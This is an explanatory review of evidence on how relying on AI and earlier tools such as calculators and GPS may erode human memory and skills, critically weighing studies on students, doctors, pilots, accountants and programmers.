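# Slow harms from AI to human memory, judgment and meaning, and why they are hard to see as risks

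## What is a slow harm, and when is a lost ability a harm at all?

Slow harms from AI are gradual losses of human ability, judgment or purpose that occur as people hand more of their tasks to AI systems. Psychologists and education researchers have studied parts of this subject for decades, mostly in the use of older tools such as calculators. These harms matter for AI policy because a skill that fades through disuse does not resemble the accidents and attacks that people usually think of as risks.

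Suppose a doctor who searches the bowel for growths with a camera starts using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and she finds more growths than she used to. Some months later, on a day when the system is down, she finds fewer than she did before she had it. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar drop in a colonoscopy study, in which detection without AI fell once the doctors had an AI tool.

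### The terms

Capacity is what a person or institution can do without the AI system. The doctor's assisted performance, or how well she does the task with the system, went up. Her unassisted performance, or how well she does the same task after losing access to it, went down. Unassisted performance is the usual measure of capacity, but it is imperfect because someone who has relied on the system's marks for months may do badly on the first day without them and recover within the week. A claim of loss also needs a baseline, a measurement from before the change, to distinguish a doctor who has got worse from one who was never very good.

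When the doctor lets the system look for her, she is engaging in cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes what a task demands of the mind, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. Offloading comes in degrees. Cash and colleagues describe a student with a maths problem who could have an AI submit the answer, review the AI's solution afterwards, also ask for an explanation, or ask only for a hint about how to start. They expect these choices to affect the student differently. *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies*, a scoping review, uses a separate term, task substitution, for handing over a whole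 activity such as drafting a text. The distinction matters because a person who hands over part of a task still practises the rest of it.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from which people normally learn it. The doctor in the example is deskilled, while a trainee who has never examined a patient without the marks may be never-skilled, and both could get the same score on an unassisted test. Drift is a slow change in one direction, in steps too small to attract attention. If a detection rate slips by a tenth of a percentage point a week, no single week looks unusual, but the rate is down about five points after a year.

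All of this concerns skills, which Cash and colleagues separate from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention. They expect skills to suffer when people stop practising them. They are less worried about the basic abilities, partly because decades of attempts to train them have mostly improved performance only on the trained task, and something so hard to improve may also be hard to damage. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since an ability that barely responds to a few weeks of training could still decline over twenty years of disuse. They leave open what prolonged offloading does, especially in early childhood.

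### The pocket calculator

Losing a skill is not in itself a harm. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) point out in *Position* that people have always moved memory and calculation into tools, and that this often reorganised mental work without an overall decline. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* draws on the "extended mind" theory of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a person's mind includes the tools that help them think. On that view, a person who moves a sum from their brain to a device loses nothing, at least while the device stays within reach.

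Calculators are the best-studied case. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) recounts that a four-function model cost nearly $50 in 1974, when the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics began encouraging their use in classrooms. Prices fell sharply within a few years, but in the early 1980s fewer than one in five elementary teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons.

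The lost skills were procedures done on paper. Few adults today extract a square root by hand or look up a logarithm in a printed table, and many would hesitate over long division. Some of this loss comes from lack of practice, and some was deliberate. Ellington cites a 1981 review by Rabe, who noted that teachers with calculators in the classroom became more selective about which paper-and-pencil skills they required. Children who never learned the square-root procedure are never-skilled in the strict sense, but this was intentional, because adults judged that the time had better uses.

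Teaching with calculators appears to have raised pupils' assisted performance in arithmetic a good deal and left their unassisted performance roughly where it was. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review of evidence for English schools, compares two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covers 79 studies and Ellington (2003) covers 54. Both report effect sizes, here the gap in standard deviations between the average scores of pupils taught with calculators and pupils taught without them. When the test allowed calculators, pupils taught with them scored higher on computation by 0.64 in the older analysis and 0.41 in the newer one. When the test banned calculators, the gaps were 0.14 and −0.02.

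The one exception was Grade 4, when pupils are nine or ten, where Hembree and Dessart found that pupils who used calculators did worse, by 0.15. Similarly, in international tests from 2007, Year 5 pupils (the same age) scored lower in countries that let them use calculators freely, while Year 9 pupils scored higher. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. But *The Calculator Question* (Cavanagh, 2008) describes an experiment at Vanderbilt University in which whether elementary pupils benefited from a calculator depended on whether they already knew their multiplication facts. It seems to matter that pupils learn the basic skill before they use the tool.

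The teaching also matters. In a project in England in the 1980s and 1990s, pupils had calculators throughout primary school, but their teachers encouraged them to develop their own methods of mental calculation, showed them how to break numbers into easier parts, and expected them to judge when a calculator was worth using. A follow-up study described by Hodgen and colleagues found that these pupils were more fluent in arithmetic than a comparison group and used calculators less often.

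This evidence is good but has two weaknesses. Most of the studies tested pupils immediately after the teaching, and too few tested them again later to support conclusions about retention, where a slow loss would appear. The two meta-analyses are also not fully independent, because Ellington wrote her dissertation under Dessart and followed Hembree's method. NCTM's *Calculator Use*, a wider synthesis of nearly 200 studies, also reports no damage to procedural skill, but NCTM had promoted calculators since 1974.

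Still, hardly anyone regrets losing the ability to work out square roots by hand, and few people ever did long division for pleasure. Calculators are cheap and nearly everywhere, so a flat battery delays the user by only a minute. They give the right answer to whatever the user keys in. Both meta-analyses found small gains in problem solving, with effect sizes of about 0.2.

It is unclear how much of this reassurance carries over to AI. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* contrasts calculators, which take over computation, with generative AI, which can also take over reasoning and evaluation. Evan Risko, one of the two psychologists who defined offloading, told Time (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours". The calculator studies can't settle whether that is bad. The calculator case does provide a list of reasons why one particular loss was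 harmless, but any of them can fail to apply to another skill.

### Three tests for harm

A lost ability is a harm if people need it when the tool fails, if they need it to check the tool, or if exercising it is valuable in itself.

**When the tool fails.** An airline pilot leaves much of a flight to the autopilot. If it disconnects in a storm, somebody has to fly the aircraft by hand immediately, with no replacement autopilot available. Hand-flying therefore passes this test easily, and long division does not. The two differ in how much warning the user gets and how much harm a few bad minutes can do.

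Counting as a harm does not mean that the tool was a mistake. Suppose the doctor found 60 of every 100 growths before she had the AI system, finds 70 with it, and now finds 50 without it. If the system works for a share *p* of her patients, she finds on average 70*p* + 50(1 − *p*) growths per 100, which is more than her old 60 whenever *p* is above one half. More generally, with baseline *B*, assisted performance *A* and unassisted performance *U* (where *A* is above *B* and *B* above *U*), the tool pays for itself when

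*p* > (*B* − *U*) / (*A* − *U*).

The figures are made up, but the formula shows the problem with drift. If the doctor's unassisted performance keeps falling, from 50 to 30, the system has to be available for more than three-quarters of her patients for her to break even, yet her assisted results will not have changed. The formula also treats all failures alike, although a system that drops out at random is much less dangerous than one that drops out on the hardest cases.

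**Checking a tool takes some skill.** A shopkeeper multiplies 4.8 by 21 on a calculator, misses the decimal point, and gets 1,008. She will catch the mistake if she can see that the answer should be near 5 times 20, or 100. This takes only a feel for size, which is why Hodgen and colleagues want schools to teach estimation alongside calculators. A person can therefore forget long multiplication and still check the answer. Rabe's review mentions teachers who saw pupils with calculators question whether their answers were reasonable more often than other pupils did.

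Many tasks that people now give to AI systems lack such an easy check. To find out whether a summary of a forty-page contract omits an important clause, someone has to read and understand the contract, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save. When checking a task takes the same skill as doing it, people who lose the skill can no longer check the AI's work. This is probably the largest practical difference between AI and the calculator.

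**Valuable in itself.** Time lists wedding toasts among the things people now write with AI. A father might lose the ability to write one on his own, yet have an AI system that never fails him. He would still have lost something, even if the AI's speech were better. His guests value a toast partly because he found the words himself, and he gets something from finding them.

This test is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about which activities have such value, and exam scores can't resolve the disagreement. Another father may hate writing and feel only relief. It makes sense to ask the people concerned, but someone who has never acquired a skill is badly placed to judge what it would have been worth to them.

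### How long a loss lasts

Some lost abilities can be recovered quickly. An adult who has forgotten long division can probably relearn it in an afternoon, since the steps fit on one page and part of the memory is usually still there. Cash and colleagues list as open questions whether a refresher course would restore professional skills and how often people would need one. They also do not know how far a skill's resistance to decay depends on how well the person had learned it before the AI arrived.

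Other losses last a lifetime. One possible reason is that some abilities may have to form during certain periods in childhood, so a child who relies on AI through such a period may never fully catch up. For AI, this remains a conjecture. A lack of retraining is likely to affect more people. People mostly train once, at the start of a career, and few employers will give a forty-five-year-old specialist two years to learn to work without the system, so she won't learn the skill even though she could in principle.

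The longest losses last more than a generation because nobody is left to teach the skill. People could relearn the square-root procedure from an old textbook even if everyone alive had forgotten it, but much professional skill is learned by working for years beside someone who has it. As experts who have lost such a skill retire and people who never learned it replace them, a profession can become unable to recover it, even if no individual gets worse that year. Such a loss can deserve attention while it is still small, because it becomes much harder to reverse once the last competent teachers leave.

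### How a slow harm differs from a catastrophe

A catastrophe is a discrete event, or a short run of events, that causes death, injury or economic loss on a very large scale. Unlike a catastrophe, a slow harm develops so gradually that nobody can say when it began. Investigators can generally look for a failure or an attacker behind a catastrophe, but skills can fade while every system works as its makers intended and every user makes a sensible choice about the next task. Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, this pattern extends to whole societies, with people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

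The difference in visibility follows partly from the other two. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) observes that harm to cognition is less tangible than, say, a violent image on a screen, and harder to identify early. The harm is also hard to see because hospitals, firms and schools mostly record assisted performance, or how well people do with the tools they have, and those figures can keep rising for years while capacity falls.

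## Does relying on a machine weaken memory?

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who has invented writing and shows it to King Thamus. Theuth expects it to improve people's memories. Thamus replies that people who rely on it will stop practising their memory and become forgetful. He adds that they will pick up a great deal without proper teaching, and so acquire "the appearance of wisdom" without being wise.

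Forgetting something and overestimating how well one understands it are separate problems. A woman who keeps every appointment in a diary may remember none of them and know that she doesn't. A student who has read a polished summary may remember it well and still overrate how much he understands.

The complaint about forgetting can also mean that someone who saves a phone number never learns that number, or that after years of saving numbers she gets worse at learning anything, including things she can't save. Thamus seems to mean the second, broader claim, since he blames a lack of practice. Nobody measured people's memory before writing spread, so we can't tell from history whether he was right.

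### Facts that people look up or ask for

Memories get stronger when people have to work to recall them. Someone who struggles for a few seconds to recall a Spanish word, and gets it, has a better chance of recalling it next month than someone who rereads it in a list. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) cites a review of 50 classroom experiments in which such retrieval consistently helped students remember. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such obstacles "desirable difficulties" because they slow people down during study but help them later. Spacing out study sessions has the same effect, as does producing an answer instead of recognising it.

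Looking something up spares people the effort of recalling it. Asking a chatbot does the same, and the chatbot can also do the summarising and organising that would have taken a student through the material several times. People may not notice the effect on their memory, because the conditions in which they perform best while studying are often the opposite of those that help them remember later.

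In *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011), participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the statements to remain available recalled fewer of them, but were better at recalling where to find them. A separate experiment suggested that hard questions make computer-related ideas come to mind more readily, an effect called priming. The Social Sciences Replication Project (2018), which repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, could not reproduce the priming result. It did not repeat the recall experiments, so the failed replication is weak evidence about them.

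The British Psychological Society pointed out that the research did not involve the internet, and that people might have done the same with notebooks or after telling the facts to a friend. If so, Sparrow and colleagues found something about external storage in general, which is roughly what Thamus complained about. Remembering where a fact is stored instead of the fact itself also seems sensible for trivia, since a person who remembers the right folder can retrieve the fact in seconds, but it seems worse for a student who wants to know the material.

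Barcaui tested that case with 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university. Each had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. A random half could use ChatGPT however they liked, while the other half could use only notes, books and ordinary web search. Forty-five days later, 85 of them took a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12).

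This is fairly good evidence by the standards of the subject, because Barcaui randomly assigned students to use ChatGPT or not and tested them long after they had studied. But over a quarter of the students dropped out, and Barcaui did not monitor whether the second group avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic while the test covered the whole set, so it is unclear how many questions covered a given student's topic.

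A bigger problem is that nobody tested the students right after they studied. Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but his forgetting curves start both groups at 100% on the first day. The ChatGPT users may have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at an ordinary rate.

The students who used ChatGPT reported studying for less time, an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8 for the others. After adjusting for study time, Barcaui still finds a gap in scores, though it shrinks from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. The adjustment is somewhat doubtful because the two groups' study times overlap only a little, so it depends heavily on the ChatGPT users who studied most and the other students who studied least. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the means and standard deviations for study time imply a t statistic of about 11, but Barcaui reports 4.92. If shorter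 study time explains most of the gap, students could avoid much of it by studying longer, with or without ChatGPT.

*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, cites a much larger analysis from the same year of 3.2 million student interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time studying the kinds of problem they could give to a chatbot, and scores on later supervised tests of retention showed a lasting decline. Nobody assigned these students to use or avoid AI, and much else in education changed over the decade, but the pattern is consistent with Barcaui's findings.

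### Remembering one's own essay

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, studied people who use AI to write. They asked 54 people, mostly students at universities around Boston, to write essays in 20 minutes on prompts from the SAT, an American college admissions test. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used web search with AI answers switched off, and a third had only their own heads. Everyone stayed in the same group for three sessions. After each one, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. This is how many of the 18 in each group got it right:

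| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| Web search | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| No tools | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The zero comes from the only session in which participants didn't know they would be asked to quote their essays. Once they expected the question, most of the ChatGPT group could do it. It seems people can finish an essay with ChatGPT without taking it in, but can still take in most of it if they have a reason to.

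Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, doubt that quoting a single sentence measures learning at all. ChatGPT's sentences may just be more complicated and harder to memorise. Summarising their main arguments would have been a better test, and Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants to do this but did not report the results. The web searchers quoted their own writing about as well as the people with no tools, which fits badly with the idea that memory suffers in proportion to how much people offload.

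The interviews give some support to the complaint about false wisdom. In the first session, half of the ChatGPT group claimed full ownership of their essays and 17 of the 18 were satisfied with them, though none could quote a line correctly. Barcaui hypothesizes a similar effect, which he calls "borrowed competence", where fluent explanations from an AI make people feel that they have mastered material when they haven't. The interviews are also weak evidence, because some participants had used ChatGPT mainly to check their grammar or to translate.

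The fourth session is more relevant to lasting loss because it was a kind of withdrawal test, in which researchers remove the AI system and compare its former users with people who never had it, or with their own earlier results. Eighteen participants came back, and each wrote on a topic they had already written about. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and nine who had written unaided now used it.

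In one of these groups, seven of the nine people could quote their new essay correctly, while in the other only one could. It is not clear which group was which. In the interview results, the seven seem to be the former ChatGPT users, now writing on their own, but Stanković and colleagues note that the paper's discussion reverses the groups. If the interview results are right, most people who had written three essays with ChatGPT could still quote their fourth, which is evidence against a lasting effect on memory. If the discussion is right, the result is evidence for a lasting effect, though from very few people. The results for the earlier essays are clearer. Only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three of the prompts they had written about, compared with all nine people in the other group.

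Kosmyna and colleagues also recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. They measured connectivity, or how strongly the signals at pairs of electrodes depend on each other. They report that connectivity was strongest in people who wrote unaided, weaker in the web searchers and weakest in the ChatGPT group. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity than the unaided group had reached by its third session. Kosmyna and colleagues see this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up while the AI saves people effort.

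However, the former ChatGPT users' connectivity was still higher than the unaided group's had been in its first session. That looks like the fairer comparison, because both groups were then writing their first unaided essay of the study, and it shows no loss among the former ChatGPT users. They did have the advantage of a familiar topic.

The statistics are hard to trust. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study like this would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues limited themselves to 1,000 analyses of electrode pairs without explaining how they chose them or describing clearly how they corrected for running so many. Without correction, about 50 of 1,000 tests would come out significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Kosmyna and colleagues also count a connection as significant when it is stronger in one group than in another,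 so a low count does not mean that a group's brains were less active overall. The Decoder reports that they acknowledge the small sample and the limits of testing only one chatbot.

Even a solid finding of weaker brain connectivity during AI use would not show damage. The brain could simply be doing less work at the time, just as a healthy heart beats more slowly on a bus than on a brisk walk.

### Does memory itself get worse?

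Satellite navigation offers a better test of Thamus's larger claim, because people have relied on it for years and researchers can put them somewhere new without it. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. The drivers explored virtual mazes with paths leading out from a central platform and landmarks, such as mountains and trees, all around. They had to learn which paths held objects.

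One way to do this is to learn where each path lies in relation to the landmarks, which depends on the hippocampus, a brain region that also supports memory for events. The other is to learn a habit, such as going left on seeing the pyramids, which resembles following a GPS device's instructions. To tell which method people had used, Dahmani and Bohbot rearranged the choice of paths so that anyone relying on the habit would go the wrong way.

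Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first trial after this change (a correlation of −0.22). They also drew poorer maps of a maze (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). These correlations are small. A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS use accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's scores. Heavy users also showed no sign of taking longer to learn the mazes.

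The evidence of decline over time rests on 13 people. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned a follow-up, and three years later many of the drivers had left the city or could not be reached. Among the 13, those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more steeply on one of the trials with rearranged paths (−0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52). With so few people, these estimates are very imprecise, and the 95% interval for the first runs from −0.91 to −0.10. Only three of the 11 navigation measures were significantly related to hours of GPS use.

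People who are bad at finding their way may simply use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot reject this explanation because heavier users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But the self-ratings were a poor guide to ability in the same study, where people who rated themselves highly did slightly worse once the paths had changed. The equivalent check in the follow-up is even weaker, because the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rated sense of direction has an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which rules out almost nothing. *How is GPS used?* lists other studies in which people who depend more on GPS are more anxious about navigating and learn the layout of new places less well. These findings are also correlations, so they have the same problem.

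A much larger body of evidence points the other way. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 studies covering 411,430 adults over 50 to test the "digital dementia" hypothesis, which predicts that a lifetime of using technology worsens cognitive abilities. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet were less likely to have cognitive impairment, with an odds ratio of 0.42. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, about 10 in every 100 users would be. Benge and Scullin suggest that technology may protect people by keeping them mentally active and socially connected, and by helping them remember things through calendars and reminders.

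Selection could produce the same result. Suppose technology has no effect on the brain, but 80% of healthy older people use the internet and only 63% of those with early impairment do, because the other 37% find it too confusing. The odds ratio would then be about 0.43, almost exactly the pooled figure. Such selection is plausible. *The Critical Moderating Role of Cognitive Function in Digital Inclusion* cites research in which older adults' processing speed and working memory predicted whether they adopted technology and used it successfully.

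Benge and Scullin report that the link remained after adjustment for education, wealth and health. But the individual studies adjusted for different things. *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (Benge and Scullin, 2026) breaks down the adjustments made in 54 studies, of which 15 controlled for socioeconomic status and 22 for health. Controlling for income also does not account for undiagnosed early decline.

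Studies that follow people over time are less prone to this problem because they can start with people who are still well. In the pooled results, users' rate of cognitive decline was about a quarter lower (a hazard ratio of 0.74). But memory can begin to slip years before a diagnosis, and follow-up averaged about six years, so when the studies began, some people may already have been giving up computers because their memory was slipping. Benge and Scullin call for research that tests causation in both directions.

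Still, none of the 57 studies showed a higher risk of dementia among users, which counts against the view that digital tools severely damage memory. The result is much weaker evidence about AI, because these people first used computers as adults, after decades of remembering things without them, so never-skilling could hardly appear in the data. Learning to use a computer at 60 also takes mental effort, which people often use chatbots to avoid.

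Studies fairly consistently find that people remember less of the particular things they save, look up or hand to a chatbot, at least when they have no special reason to try. Nobody has shown the same for memory as a general ability. Showing it would require finding that people who had relied on AI for a long time remembered new material, learned without AI, less well than similar people who had never relied on it. Barcaui tested students on a subject they had prepared with ChatGPT, and the clearest failure in the essay experiment was with text that ChatGPT had helped to write. Dahmani and Bohbot came closer, because the mazes were new to the drivers, but they tested only spatial memory and could follow only 13 people. Researchers have taken AI away and then given people new tasks, but mostly to test problem-solving, which depends on practised skill in a way that memory in general may not.

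## Do people lose skills, or fail to learn them, when AI does the work?

Deskilling is when experts lose skills they already had, and never-skilling is when learners fail to develop them. Researchers can look for deskilling by comparing experts with their own earlier performance. Learners have little earlier skill to measure against, so researchers have to compare them with a similar group that learned without AI.

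### Experts out of practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in automated industrial plants, where operators watched the machinery and took over when something went wrong. Automation removed the everyday work that had kept them in practice and left them with the emergencies, which take more skill.

Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an expert operator who has only watched a plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. To raise the temperature in a tank, an experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature settles at the new level, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far, and sets it swinging around the target. If the temperature swings when the out-of-practice expert takes control, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction.

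She expected knowledge to fade too, because people recall best what they use often. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely take over.

Bainbridge argued for these effects without measuring them. Airline pilots are a good group to measure because they have relied on autopilots for decades. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) cites research that links fatal crashes to pilots' loss of skill. In the best-known case, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died. A crash can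 show that pilots handled an emergency badly, but not whether they would have handled it better ten years earlier.

In a more direct test, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots' hand-flying was somewhat rusty but mostly sound, which fits badly with Bainbridge's expectation about physical skills. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. So the hand-flying practice that regulators encourage may not protect the skills that fade most. The study had no baseline, so it is unclear how much skill the pilots had lost.

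### The colonoscopy study

The main evidence on experts and AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths at the end of 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors, who averaged 28 years of experience, performed both sets.

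The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) reported this as a relative drop of about a fifth.

The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. The later patients were also slightly younger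 and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the reason for the colonoscopy was missing for more than a third of patients.

The drop was also uneven. It was largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which could have happened if those centres had a few lucky months beforehand. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. So much of the effect coming from five doctors would be odd if AI made doctors careless in general.

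With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before the system arrived. This is even harder to explain, because a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case part of the drop without AI was not a loss of skill either. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups had already got used to AI and did worse than usual without it. Their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

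Even if the doctors did get worse, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason, because they still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues assume that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. That would be more a bad habit than a lost skill, and doctors might break it within weeks if they knew about it, though it would still matter to patients in the meantime. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same, but the study was too small to rule out a change of nearly half.

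### Accountants without their software

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had relied on software for one accounting process for years. When the firm replaced the software with a less automated product, its accountants could no longer do the work. UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024) describes the task as accounting for fixed assets, such as machines and buildings that a company keeps for years, and adds that clients suffered significant disruption. One accountant told the researchers that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

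Managers decided to drop the software even though it had not failed, according to *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), which is apparently about the same firm. People can therefore lose a reliable tool because someone cancels a contract, and they may then need the old skill for months rather than for a few minutes during an outage.

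The accountants couldn't do the task at all, so this case is stronger evidence of a loss than the colonoscopy study. But it is weaker evidence of how common such losses are, because the researchers picked a firm where things had gone wrong. Without baseline scores, it is hard to tell which accountants had forgotten the process and which had joined later and never learned it. The software predated ChatGPT, so a firm can lose a skill this way without using generative AI.

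### Pupils learning mathematics

Researchers can study learners more rigorously than they can study experts, because they can assign some people to learn with AI and others without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

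One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutor built on the same model. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the tutor used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group on practice problems, and those with the tutor did 127% better. When the pupils lost access to AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the tutored pupils scored about the same as the textbook group.

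The tutor seems to have prevented the harm, but pupils who used it did no better on the test than the textbook group, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the textbook group last, though it tied for first on the test. The trial can't establish how much of the protection came from giving hints instead of answers, because the tutor also included material from teachers, which the other AI system lacked.

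### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 adults who already programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program run several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

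The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, but the AI group was not reliably faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

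The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what caused them, while the typical AI user ran into only one. Shen and Tamkin think this explains much of the difference in learning. If so, the AI users got less practice at the skill they would most need for checking AI-written code.

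Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
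| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

Half of these people learned very little, and the other half did about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. The two highest scorers also had the AI write code, so that does not seem to be the whole problem. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may simply have been better programmers or more interested in Trio.

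The instructions probably reduced how much participants learned. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat fee, so participants had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. Some AI users said afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention. The result probably applies best to people who work under time pressure, which includes many junior programmers.

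### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports the largest set of experiments on adults. Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online research platform to test whether AI makes people worse at a task once they can no longer use it, and whether it makes them give up sooner.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, some as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 and others with three steps. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer immediately. Participants could skip any problem and weren't penalized for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

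People who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. The AI users also skipped problems more often, 20% of the time compared with 11%.

This comparison is seriously flawed because the control group lost most of its weakest members, while the AI group kept most of its own. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who couldn't do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by asking the AI for the answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. If all the excluded people would have failed every one of the last three problems, the average score on those problems for everyone who started would be about 55% in both groups. That assumption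 is extreme, but the calculation shows that the first experiment can't establish how big the effect is, or even whether there is one.

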